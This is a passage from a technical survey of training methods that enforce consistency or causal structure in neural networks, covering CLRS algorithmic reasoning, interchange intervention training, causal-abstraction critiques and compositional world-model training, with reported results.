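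The ROPES results are evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Every question in the bundles already had a label, yet Dua and colleagues' loss improved performance on new questions by 10.9 points. The gain was only 3.8 points on the official test set, which differs more from the training data, so the model may have learned something narrower than the intended reasoning.

If a rule fixes the answer to an unlabelled second question, requiring agreement with a correct first answer amounts to labelling the second question. If the first answer is wrong, the model can memorise a matching wrong answer to the second. Generating new partner questions throughout training would make memorisation harder, because there would be no fixed list to store. Asai and Hajishirzi instead chose their generated questions once and reused them throughout.

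A larger cohort makes memorisation harder only in some designs. If a model answers each question separately, a larger cohort just gives it more answers to store. In *CC-LEARN*, one program must serve all six questions, and the model that writes it never sees the questions' details, so it cannot store an answer for each. The size of the cohort affects how often a bad program passes by luck. For six yes/no questions with independent random guesses, the chance of passing is 34% if four correct answers are enough, 11% if five are needed and under 2% if all six are. Ye and colleagues compared cohorts of six with single questions but tested no sizes in between, so their results do not show how the benefit changes with size.

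Held-out combinations are a harder test, because a stored response to a demonstrated task doesn't help with a new one. The robot models with ordinary training failed this test almost completely. CRAFT's success is good evidence that a model can learn to recombine skills. However, its changed instructions came from the same 12 combinations that Yang and colleagues later tested, although no demonstration showed the robot carrying them out. The test would be stricter if some combinations were also left out of the changed instructions.

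Information is harder to withhold from a large language model, which may already have learned the facts relevant to a question. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on 1,519 yes/no questions about biomedical passages. Without the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance score. The paper found no sign that they had memorised the dataset, so they were most likely using general biomedical knowledge. Such a model could answer two questions about a passage consistently without using the passage.

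Changing the facts in a problem can help separate recall from reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test for mathematics problems in which a small change in meaning should change the answer, while a paraphrase should not. A model that recalls a stored answer will tend to repeat it after the change in meaning and may no longer give it after the paraphrase.

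Memorising text does not seem, by itself, to make a model's answers consistent. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared models' answers across paraphrases of sentences from their training data and of newer sentences. The models were no more consistent on the training data, and the correlation between paraphrases was below 0.2 for all but one model. But the study tested existing models without training them to agree, so it does not show whether a consistency loss would lead a model to memorise matching answers.

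## Inputs on which an algorithm takes the same step

Pairs are easier to construct when the intended solution is a known algorithm, because a program can run it and record every step. Algorithms also provide a natural out-of-distribution test. A sorting algorithm works on a list of any length, so a network that has learned it should too.

### Thirty algorithms and their recorded states

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) collects 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including ones for sorting, searching, matching strings and finding shortest routes. Each example is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a sorting task, each number is a node, and the network must output a pointer from each number to the one just before it in sorted order. For [2, 1, 3], the 3 points to the 2, the 2 points to the 1,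 and the 1 points to itself.

The examples also include *hints*, the algorithm's recorded intermediate states. For bubble sort, a hint gives the current order of the list and the two numbers to compare next. In the standard setup, a graph neural network, whose nodes repeatedly exchange messages, predicts the next hint at every step and feeds its prediction into the following step. The network receives hints only during training, where they provide much more help than end-task supervision because they label latent decisions.

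Training inputs have at most 16 items and test inputs have 64, and accuracy often falls sharply at the larger size. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) report in *FloydNet* that one version of their network scored 100% on a string-matching algorithm at the training size and 27.4% at the test size.

### Which part of the state matters

Bubble sort goes through a list from the left, compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. On [2, 1, 3] it begins by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them. It does the same on [2, 1, 5, 3]. On [2, 5, 1, 3] it compares 2 with 5 and does not swap them. Whether the extra 5 changes the first step therefore depends on its position.

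Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, turn this observation into a training method called Hint-ReLIC. They divide the algorithm's state at step t, written Xₜ, into two parts. The stable part, Xₜˢ, determines the next step, and the changeable part, Xₜᶜ, can take any value without affecting it. In bubble sort, Xₜˢ is the two numbers under comparison and Xₜᶜ is the rest of the list. If Yₜ₊₁ is the next hint for a chosen node or edge, the assumption is that

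P(Yₜ₊₁ | Xₜˢ) is the same whatever value we give to Xₜᶜ

The part of the input that determines the next step changes as the algorithm runs, because each step compares different numbers. The network receives the whole state with no indication of which part matters, so Bevilacqua and colleagues construct a second input that differs from the first only in the part that doesn't affect the next step.

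### Constructing the second input

Depth-first search explores a graph by following one path as far as it can before backing up, and the CLRS version tries lower-numbered neighbours first. Suppose it is about to enter node 4 from node 2. Bevilacqua and colleagues add new nodes with higher numbers and connect them to node 4. The search can reach the new nodes only after it has entered node 4, so every step up to that point is unchanged. Bevilacqua and colleagues compare the two inputs over those steps only.

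For shortest routes and similar tasks, Bevilacqua and colleagues add a group of nodes with no connection to the original graph. For sorting, they add numbers to the end of the list, which leaves the recorded steps intact only for insertion sort. Bubble sort makes two comparisons on its first pass through [2, 1, 3], then returns to the start of the list for its third. If the list has a fourth number, the third comparison involves that number instead. The researchers accept this mismatch to keep the method simple, and treat the original list's steps as if they also applied to the longer one.

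Each training input has one altered copy, and the algorithm is never run on that copy. A copy has at most one more node than the largest training input, so the network is not trained on anything close to 64 items.

### The contrastive and KL terms

In the search example, the network has a separate representation for each node that could be the parent of node 4. The representation of the true parent, node 2, should be similar in the two graphs, and it should differ from the other candidates' representations. The contrastive term for this comparison is

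loss = −ln [exp(s₊) / Σ exp(s₋)]

where s₊ is the similarity between the two representations of node 2, and the sum covers the similarities s₋ between node 2 in one graph and every other candidate in the other. Before this calculation, the method divides each raw similarity by 0.1, which magnifies small differences. If the raw similarity is 0.8 for the true parent and 0.5 and 0.4 for two other candidates, the loss is −2.69. If all three are equal, it is 0.69.

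The KL term, which has a weight of 1, converts the similarities into a probability distribution over the candidates and penalises differences between the distributions that come from different pairings of the original and altered inputs. The two terms replace the usual loss on hint predictions. The method still needs the hints, because they identify the true parent at each step and show where an addition is safe.

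### What the invariance theorem assumes

Bevilacqua and colleagues prove that a representation trained on the contrastive task can also give invariant predictions of the next step. The contrastive task is a *refinement* of next-step prediction, meaning that it makes at least as many distinctions. If Yᴿ is the answer to the finer task and f is the network's representation, then

P(Y | f) = Σ P(Y | Yᴿ) × P(Yᴿ | f)

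where the sum covers all values of Yᴿ. The first factor does not depend on the changeable part of the state, by assumption. If the second factor doesn't depend on it either, neither does the prediction of the next step.

The theorem does not prove that the method improves out-of-distribution generalisation, although the paper's abstract says it does. It assumes the representation is already invariant to every permissible change, whereas training only encourages invariance, using a small sample of changes. The theorem also allows wrong predictions, such as the same prediction for every input.

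The proof also assumes that each state contains everything that determines the next one. The theorem applies to the trained network only if the algorithm takes the same step on the altered inputs, which it does not for bubble sort, quicksort and heapsort. Heapsort had the largest improvement, so the theorem cannot explain the method's best result.

### Results on lists and graphs of 64 items

Bevilacqua and colleagues started from Triplet-GMPNN, a graph neural network that Ibarz and colleagues introduced in 2022. In a second change, unrelated to consistency, they add a pointer from node B to node A whenever a hint contains one from A to B. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately. Scores are F1 percentages, which for pointers means the percentage that are correct, and the last row is the average over all 17 algorithms tested with the new loss.

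| Algorithm | No hints | Ordinary hints | Ordinary hints, reversed pointers | New loss | New loss, reversed pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 77.2 | 95.2 |
| Quicksort | 71.6 | 70.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 | 93.3 |
| Insertion sort | 77.3 | 75.3 | 87.2 | 67.8 | 92.7 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest routes between all pairs of nodes) | 40.8 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 57.4 | 72.2 |
| Strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another) | 57.6 | 38.5 | 31.4 | 81.4 | 76.8 |
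| Bellman–Ford (shortest routes from one node) | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 50.4 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Average of 17 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 85.4 | 93.0 |

The two changes work much better together than separately. Reversed pointers raise the average by 1.5 points under ordinary hint supervision and by 7.6 under the new loss. On Floyd–Warshall, reversed pointers make no difference without the new loss. On depth-first search, which is not in the table, they raised the score from 39.7 to 100 without the new loss. Bevilacqua and colleagues therefore did not apply the loss there.

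Ordinary hint supervision gave a lower average than no hints. Hint-ReLIC replaces the usual hint loss with its own. On heapsort, it scored 63 points higher than the network with ordinary hints but only 27 points higher than the one without hints. Some of the 63-point gain may therefore come from removing a harmful loss.

The full method did not improve scores on a few algorithms. On Bellman–Ford, it scored slightly lower than ordinary hints. On binary search, which finds a value's place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, the network without hints did best. Its lead of 3.5 points over Hint-ReLIC is uncertain, because the scores are means over three training runs, with standard errors of 1.1 and 2.1 points.

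Most of the improvement came from the contrastive term. Without the KL term, the average fell only from 93.0 to 92.3. Heapsort dropped from 95.2 to 89.4, but insertion sort rose from 92.7 to 95.1.

### Pairs that match from start to finish

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova form pairs of lists on which a sorting algorithm takes the same steps throughout. For example, [2, 1, 3] and [40, 7, 95] have the same relative order, so any algorithm that sorts by comparing numbers makes the same comparisons and moves on both. Constructing such a pair requires no hints and does not favour one sorting algorithm over another.

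The same idea works for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the nodes of a graph using edges with the lowest total weight. Common algorithms for finding these trees depend only on the ranking of the edge weights, so a program can draw new weights with the same ranking. It is not enough to match the final tree, because Kruskal's algorithm first sorts all the edges by weight, and changing the weight of an edge outside the tree can alter this order without changing the tree.

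Their contrastive term applies to every node after every step. It pulls a node's representation towards that of the corresponding node in the other input and pushes it away from those of the other nodes. Hint-ReLIC compares only the representations of particular hints, and its paired inputs need to share steps only up to a certain point.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also changed the network so that it feeds its intermediate predictions into the next step, as a network with hints does, but without labels to constrain those predictions. For tasks whose output does not depend on an item's position in the input, they removed the position information. Scores are means over five training runs.

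| Task | Earlier network without hints | Changed network | Changed network with contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 68.5 to 81.3 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Spanning tree, Kruskal | 92.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Spanning tree, Prim | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Minimum of a list | 99.2 | 99.98 | 99.99 |

The earlier network has a range of sorting scores because its number of steps depended on which algorithm it was imitating. The final score of 98.7, reached without hints, exceeds Hint-ReLIC's best sorting score of 95.2. But more of the improvement came from the changes to the network than from the pairs. The contrastive term added 8.1 points, but the standard error without it was 8.2, so the size of that gain is very uncertain. The standard error fell to 1.1 with the term, which suggests that the term mainly prevented poor training runs.

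The term had little effect on spanning trees. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it guides the network too weakly on tasks that need long chains of steps. Suitable pairs are also hard to find for other tasks. Multiplying every distance in a shortest-route problem by the same number leaves all the steps unchanged. But the network already rescales its internal values, so it learns little from such a pair. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did not apply the term to Floyd–Warshall, where their network scored 42.2 and Hint-ReLIC scored 72.2. Hint-ReLIC did better because it can use inputs that share only some of their steps or contain an irrelevant addition.

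### Are hints a good route to follow?

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoid hints partly because someone has to design them for each algorithm, and a design that suits one type of network may not suit another. They also object to making the network follow the algorithm's steps. Textbook algorithms usually do one thing at a time, while a graph neural network updates all its nodes at once. In principle, it could sort a list in a single round, with each number pointing to the largest number smaller than itself. Following insertion sort instead takes dozens of steps, which gives errors more chances to build up.

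A pair of lists with the same relative order doesn't rule out this parallel method, since it produces matching pointers for both. The loss therefore discourages the network from relying on the particular values in a list but doesn't constrain how it sorts them. Hint-ReLIC is more restrictive because, if the network used a newly added number before insertion sort had reached it, the representations of the lists with and without that number could differ, and the loss would penalise the difference.

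Another objection is that training on hints does not connect them to the answer. One part of the network converts its internal state into hints and another converts it into the output, and the two losses can fall independently. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova took networks trained on insertion sort and, on lists of 64 numbers, compared the pointers after each step with the final ones. In networks trained with hints, the hint predictions changed gradually, in roughly the algorithm's order, but had little connection to the output predictions. In networks trained without them, almost all the pointers reached their final values in the first few steps.

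Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, found that even a network with hints can finish early. When they trained the official CLRS baseline on insertion sort, the output loss fell quickly while the hint loss barely moved. They then ran the output decoder after every step, rather than only at the end as usual. For 13 of 64 lists, the result was already sorted at step 3, and for 32 it was sorted at step 4. Insertion sort finished at step 14 or 15.

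This network did not follow its hints, and the one that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova studied followed them only partly. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the two experiments used lists of different lengths, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos show losses for only 1,000 training steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the earlier work.

The early solutions, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos call a shortcut, do not follow the steps of insertion sort, but a parallel method could still sort lists of any length correctly. Whether the method is a shortcut depends on how it performs on longer lists, and this experiment used only lists of 16. Bevilacqua and colleagues report a score of 75.3 for a similar network at length 64, which makes a shortcut plausible, although imprecise comparisons between numbers could also cause the errors.

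Mylonas and Spyropoulos enforced the intended steps by building a network that must convert every node's state into one of six fixed roles after each step, such as "the number being inserted". The network receives the results of comparisons instead of computing them, and trains on the correct roles and values at every step. It sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 numbers correctly after training only on lists of 16. It needed a label for whether the current number had reached its place. Without that label it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although it had the information needed to work out the answer.

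### CLRS results in 2025 and 2026

Fixed roles of this kind came from a later method by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reports that this method, trained with the true intermediate states, solved several CLRS tasks with 100% accuracy but did not transfer well to optimisation problems that require approximate solutions.

The highest averages across all 30 algorithms come from new network designs, and neither of the top two uses a consistency loss. One of them, FloydNet, keeps a representation of every pair of nodes and updates the one for (i, k) using those for (i, j) and (j, k), for every possible intermediate node j. Yu and colleagues report that it averages 96.64%, with 100% on heapsort and 96.2% on Floyd–Warshall. On the 17 algorithms in the Hint-ReLIC comparison, FloydNet averages 98.7% and Hint-ReLIC 93.0%. FloydNet's success is partly due to the amount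 of training data, since its average over the 30 algorithms was 90.1% when it trained on a fixed set of examples instead of a continuous supply of new ones.

Yu and colleagues also trained FloydNet with and without hints. Hints raised depth-first search from 75.1% to 100% and improved four tasks that build up an answer from smaller subproblems by 6 to 10 points, but lowered Floyd–Warshall from 96.2% to 64.2% and binary search from 94.5% to 24.7%. The versions with hints had only 8 layers because predicting hints uses a lot of memory, while those without had 32 to 80, so the hints may not explain the whole difference.

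*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) also adds a training loss, which encourages the network's encoder to retain the essential information about each state, and finds consistent improvements on a wide range of CLRS tasks.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the best average as of November 2026. Without hints, separate networks for the 30 tasks averaged 97.04%, and a single network for all of them averaged 97.20%. Choosing between two designs for each task gave an average of 97.98%, but Mohsenvand made some of those choices after seeing results. With all the choices originally registered, the average was 94.77%.

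One of the two designs builds in the invariance that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova encourage with paired inputs. It receives numbers only as comparisons, such as whether one is larger than another, so replacing them with different numbers in the same order cannot change the answer. Mohsenvand checked this on 5.3 million answers from 41 trained networks, and none changed. In the other design, which receives the numbers themselves, the same replacement changed up to 636 of 2,048 Bellman–Ford answers. The order-only design answered every test input correctly on nine of 12 tasks whose answers depend only on comparisons.

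This invariance is harmful when the answer depends on more than order. Deciding whether two line segments cross requires multiplying coordinates. The design that receives the numbers scored 99.3% on this task, while the order-only design stayed near chance, at 44.3%, even when Mohsenvand supplied the product. A consistency loss that paired inputs by the order of their coordinates would cause a similar error, because two pairs of segments can have the same coordinate order but different answers.

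Invariance also cannot make up for cases missing from the training data. On strongly connected components, most of the order-only network's errors involved groups with edges entering from outside at several nodes. Such groups are rare in small graphs. Mohsenvand changed small graphs one edge at a time and added those on which several trained networks disagreed to the training set, which raised accuracy from 90.0% to 97.1%. Hand-designed graphs with many such groups raised it to 98.2%.

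## Exchanging or hiding intermediate results

A network can compute an intermediate result, give it the same value for both members of a pair, and still get its answers some other way. The insertion-sort networks that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova examined came close to this, because their hint predictions had little connection to their outputs. A loss that only enforces agreement doesn't prevent this, whether it compares the outputs of "find" or a language model's activations on two prompts. To make the answer depend on the intermediate result, a designer can exchange such results between inputs, or hide them so that the network has to work them out.

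### Swapping a partial sum

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a form of exchange called interchange intervention training. It requires a program for the task, and researchers must decide before training which neurons should hold each of the program's intermediate values.

Suppose the program is (a + b) + c, and a certain group of neurons should hold a + b. One training update has four steps:

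1. Run the network on a *source* input, say 1, 6 and 5, and record the group's activations.
2. Run the network on a *base* input, say 2, 3 and 4, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same exchange in the program. The source gives a + b = 7 and the base gives c = 4, so the new answer is 11.
4. Adjust the parameters to bring the network's output closer to 11.

Three networks that all add correctly can respond differently to this exchange:

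| How the network uses the group | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|
| It stores a + b there, and later layers add c | 11 |
| It stores a + b there, but later layers ignore it | 9 |
| It stores the whole sum there | 12 |

Only the first network has the intended structure. The activations come from the network itself, so nobody has to decide how the neurons should encode 7. The update also applies to the weights that produced the copied state, so training can change both how the network computes the partial sum and how it uses that sum.

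If the source is 1, 4 and 9 instead, a + b is 5 in both inputs, so the answer should remain 9. As with a consistency loss, we can apply this test without knowing the partial sum. However, a network that ignores the group also passes. To detect such a network, we need a source with a different partial sum, and we must know the program to work out the new answer, which a consistency loss does not require.

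In the field-goal example, the answers already in the data would be enough to expose the shortcut. If "find" returned only the 48-yard kick for the "longest" question, copying that selection into the "shortest" question would change its answer from 22 to 48. The ordinary loss on the answer would penalise this without measuring the distance between the two selections.

### What passing every swap guarantees

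If the exchange loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that a swap has the same effect on both. Geiger and colleagues measure partial success with interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer.

Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only when both its inputs are 1. Each of two neurons should hold one input, but each also picks up a little of the other:

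h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so every ordinary answer is right. If h₁ is copied from the source input (1, 0) into the run on the base input (0, 1), the program has two 1s and returns "true", but the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and returns "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%. One exchange update corrected all six without changing any ordinary answer.

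### Digits in new positions

Geiger and colleagues then tested whether exchange improves generalisation. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. For example, if the top-left digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the answer is the top-right digit. The training grids never had certain digits in certain positions, such as a 2 at the top right, and the test used these missing combinations.

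They divided an early layer of an image network into quarters, one for each digit, and exchanged the quarters. In the main version, they could also copy a digit's state into a different position. They compared this with training the network so that each digit could be read from its quarter, and with cutting up the images themselves and labelling the new grids.

| Training | Answers, training | Answers, test | Swaps, training | Swaps, test |
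|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| With a label for each digit | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| With mixed images | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Exchange within a position | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Exchange across positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Exchange across positions, with digit labels | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

The network in the fourth row passed 99.5% of swaps on the training data but still failed almost every test question. The guarantee is limited because passing swaps between familiar grids is weak evidence that a network can handle unfamiliar ones. Moving a 2 from the bottom left to the top right supplies a missing combination, whether the designer moves the activations or the pixels. Most of the gain therefore came from the new combinations, though exchanging activations was about three points better than mixing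 images.

Labelling the digits did not help by itself. This fits the idea that a network can represent a value without using it properly, although the classifiers that read the digits had not been trained on the missing combinations either.

In a second task, a network had to follow commands on a grid, such as to go to a small red circle. The scores are the percentage of test commands for which the network got the whole sequence of movements right.

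| Training | New colour combinations | New size combinations | New directions | New lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| With labels for intermediate values | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Exchange | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Exchange and labels | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Exchange and labels worked best together, probably because labels specify what a state should contain and exchange trains later layers to use it. Even so, the best network failed most of the tests that needed new sequences of movements.

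For the third task, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training on new labelled examples made by mixing phrases from different sentences gave near-perfect answers, but the network passed few of the swap tests. When training exchanged intermediate results in the sixth layer or later, both scores were close to 100%.

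The location of the exchange also matters. Exchanges in BERT's early layers gave worse results, and those close to the output of the digit network were ineffective. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, warns that results can depend on which parts of the network are assigned to which program steps.

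A related method trains language models to report their own internal signals, such as a neuron's activation. A model might infer the value from other features instead of reading the signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes replacing the signal with a random number during training and requiring the model to report that number. The random numbers cover a wider range than the original signal, which makes them harder to ignore. The paper reports better generalisation outside the training conditions.

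### Making the missing cases of a rule

Exchanging intermediate results can also supply cases that never occur in the training data. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that detect when an image breaks a known rule, such as "if there is tableware, there is a bottle". If every training image obeys the rule, a network can output "obeyed" every time without detecting either object.

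Their method, chimera training, uses features from an image network that has learned to recognise the objects. A small network called a gate receives one set of features for each side of the rule. During training, the two sets come from different images. Suppose the first image contains tableware and a bottle, and the second contains neither. Taking the tableware side from the first and the bottle side from the second gives "tableware, no bottle", which breaks the rule. In general,

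label of the mixture = rule(truth of A in image 1, truth of B in image 2)

The method needs a label for each object, but it doesn't need images that break the rule, and the mixture doesn't have to look realistic. At test time, both sets of features come from the same image.

Ascárate and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen image that obeys the rule, which is 0.5 for guessing. One baseline recognises each object separately and calculates the probability of a violation as if the objects occurred independently. CLEVRER consists of videos of colliding shapes, OpenImages of photographs, and VidOR of videos of everyday scenes.

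| Dataset | Independent objects | Both sides from one image | Chimera training, one network per rule | Chimera training, separate gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.899 |
| VidOR | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.708 | 0.724 |

The second column was almost bound to be poor, because with violations removed from the training data, a simple rule has the same label in every example. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. One network trained on mixtures does nearly as well as a set of gates arranged to match the rule, so most of the improvement comes from the new combinations, as it did with the digits.

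The gain also depends on the rule. The independence baseline already scored 0.9995 on still images of simple shapes, but it did much worse when the rule involved collisions and their timing, which are closely related. On VidOR, the object recognisers were also very inaccurate, so the baseline's input probabilities were poor.

### Can any network match any program?

Interchange intervention training fixes the location of each step of the program and trains the network to match. To study a network that is already trained, researchers often keep its weights fixed and search for the steps by training an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the answer changes as the program predicts.

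The trouble is that a powerful enough map can make almost any program fit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map exists between any network and any program for the same task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output.
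- The network has room for the program's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can send each swap to an activation pattern that produces the required answer. The structure is then in the map and need not be in the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On a task that asks whether two pairs of items have the same relation, equal or unequal, their most complex map reached over 80% swap accuracy in a network with random, untrained weights. They then used Pythia, a family of small language models, to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The maps reached near-perfect swap accuracy in untrained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy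 only in the fully trained model.

The proof does not show that the map can be learned from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. The learned map failed when the training and test sentences had different names. For another program, which copies the first item and makes all the comparisons later, even the complex map stayed near 50%.

In reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts the result but argues that it applies to a very weak sense of implementing a program. Any valid map lets a researcher control the network through the program's variables, but a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. For example, a child who matches faces using a general notion of "same" should also be able to compare arrows, but there is no reason to expect this of a child who uses a lookup table for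 faces. On this view, a suitable map uses the network's own way of encoding information, and researchers should test it on data they did not use to find it.

Restricting the map to linear functions prevents the lookup-table trick but doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe maps that join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

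Suppose a language model has a gender score of −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", which plays no part in choosing a verb. Its number score is −0.8 for both, and a positive number score would make the verb plural. A map can treat the diagonal between these two scores as a single feature. If we copy the diagonal component from "woman" into "man", both scores rise by 1. The number score becomes 0.2, so "is" changes to "are". The swap succeeds, although the model never uses gender to choose between singular and plural. (The scores are illustrative.)

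Sutter and colleagues found this effect in a Pythia model, and something similar when Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds numbers. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, while adding 18 and 11 does not. Replacing the supposed "carry" feature in the first sum with the one from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81, and their map produced changes of this kind. But removing the two directions that the map used only lowered the model's accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The model may have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that it did not need the feature to add.

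These objections apply less directly to interchange intervention training, because the designer chooses the neurons in advance instead of searching for a map. The loss then changes how the network uses those neurons. The objections do apply to checking a trained network with a learned map. Such a check is more convincing if the map also works on new kinds of input, and if removing the supposed intermediate result makes the answers worse.

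### Leaving out the places on the way

Exchanging intermediate results requires access to the network's activations. In some tasks, a designer can instead leave intermediate results out of the input. The recursive model in the first section avoided its planted shortcuts because its input did not include the trace that contained them. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tests whether hiding intermediate results also helps a network learn general rules from particular facts.

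The experiments used artificial worlds, most with 1,024 states, in which actions lead from one state to another. In one world, "left" undoes "right", so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. The networks trained on 95% of these transitions and were tested on the other 5%. Each missing transition followed from the training transitions and the rule, but nobody gave the networks the rule.

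Suppose a training path starts in state 5, goes left to state 9, then goes right and returns to 5. The two training methods use the same path:

| Method | Input before the last prediction | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state training | 5, left, 9, right | 5 |
| Compositional training | 5, left, right | 5 |

In next-state training, the network only needs to memorise where "right" leads from state 9, whereas compositional training requires it to work out the combined effect of both actions. State 9 appears in the labels but not in the input, because the network must also predict the state after the first action.

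This training scores each path separately, and no loss term compares two inputs or two internal states, so its connection with consistency regularisation is indirect. "Start at 2 and go left" and "start at 1" lead to the same place, so any further action must have the same result for both. A network can do this by representing the two situations in the same way. It can also learn from paths starting at other states that going left and then right returns to the start. If it applies that pattern to state 2, and treats "start at 2 and go left" like "start at 1", it can infer that "right" leads from 1 to 2, even though no training path contains that step. This may be why hiding the states helps, although Detkov and Thomson do not test that explanation.

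### Which rules the networks learned

Detkov and Thomson tested transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. All learned the training transitions. With next-state training, their accuracy on the missing transitions was no better than chance for three rules: one action undoes another, the order of two actions doesn't matter, and two actions together equal a third. With compositional training on paths of two actions, average accuracy on these rules was 96%.

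Next-state training stayed below 1% accuracy even with larger transformers, worlds of up to 8,192 states and up to 300,000 training steps, while a compositional version of the largest transformer scored 97%. Generalisation took much longer than memorisation. In the "left undoes right" world, compositional training reached full accuracy on the training transitions after 1,200 steps, but took 16,000 steps to get half of the missing ones right.

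After next-state training, 64% of the networks' errors gave the result of another action from the same state, as if the two actions were identical. After compositional training, 36% did. The networks made this mistake even though the training data contradicted it in almost every state.

Neither method taught the network periodicity, the rule that repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the starting state, even though the data support it. Detkov and Thomson tried paths of up to eight actions, long enough to contain a complete loop, but accuracy stayed at chance. Short paths therefore can't explain the failure, and its cause is unknown.

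Part of the success on the rule that two actions equal a third came from a shortcut. If the missing fact is where action C leads from state 7, the training data might still include a path that takes A and then B from state 7 and ends in the right place. When Detkov and Thomson removed these paths, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Chance is about 0.1%, so the network was still applying the rule, but much less reliably than the 92% figure would indicate. Next-state training scored zero with or without the shortcut paths.

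### Facts that depend on other missing facts

Most of these tests needed only one inference from the training data. *Proof depth* is the smallest number of rounds of inference needed to reach a missing transition. At depth 1, all the premises are in the training data, while at depth 2 at least one premise is a missing transition of depth 1.

In a world where the order of two actions doesn't matter, compositional training on paths of two actions gave 95% accuracy at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. From depth 5, accuracy was no better than chance. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy at depth 2 to 95%, and at greater depths accuracy levelled off at roughly 20%. The number of training steps was the same, but each longer path contained more predictions to learn from.

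The transformers seem to have built later inferences on earlier ones. With paths of four actions, accuracy at depth 1 reached half its final value after 26,000 steps, and accuracy at depths 2, 3 and 4 did so after 50,000, 102,000 and 236,000. Only 3% of correct inferences appeared before the network had correctly inferred their missing premises, compared with 11% when Detkov and Thomson shuffled the transitions within each depth to remove any real dependence. Learning easy transitions before hard ones therefore does not explain the pattern alone.

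### Rooms and family trees

Detkov and Thomson also used a simulated room, where an agent's movements mostly obey the same rules. Stepping forward and then right usually leads to the same place as stepping right and then forward, unless an object is in the way. When the networks predicted the next image, next-state training scored 50% on "one action undoes another" and 51% on "order doesn't matter", while compositional training scored 83% and 93%. Shifting the current image's pixels scored 41% and 44%, so next-state training had taught the networks little about the room. When the networks predicted positions instead, next-state training fell to chance, while compositional training scored 94% and 98%.

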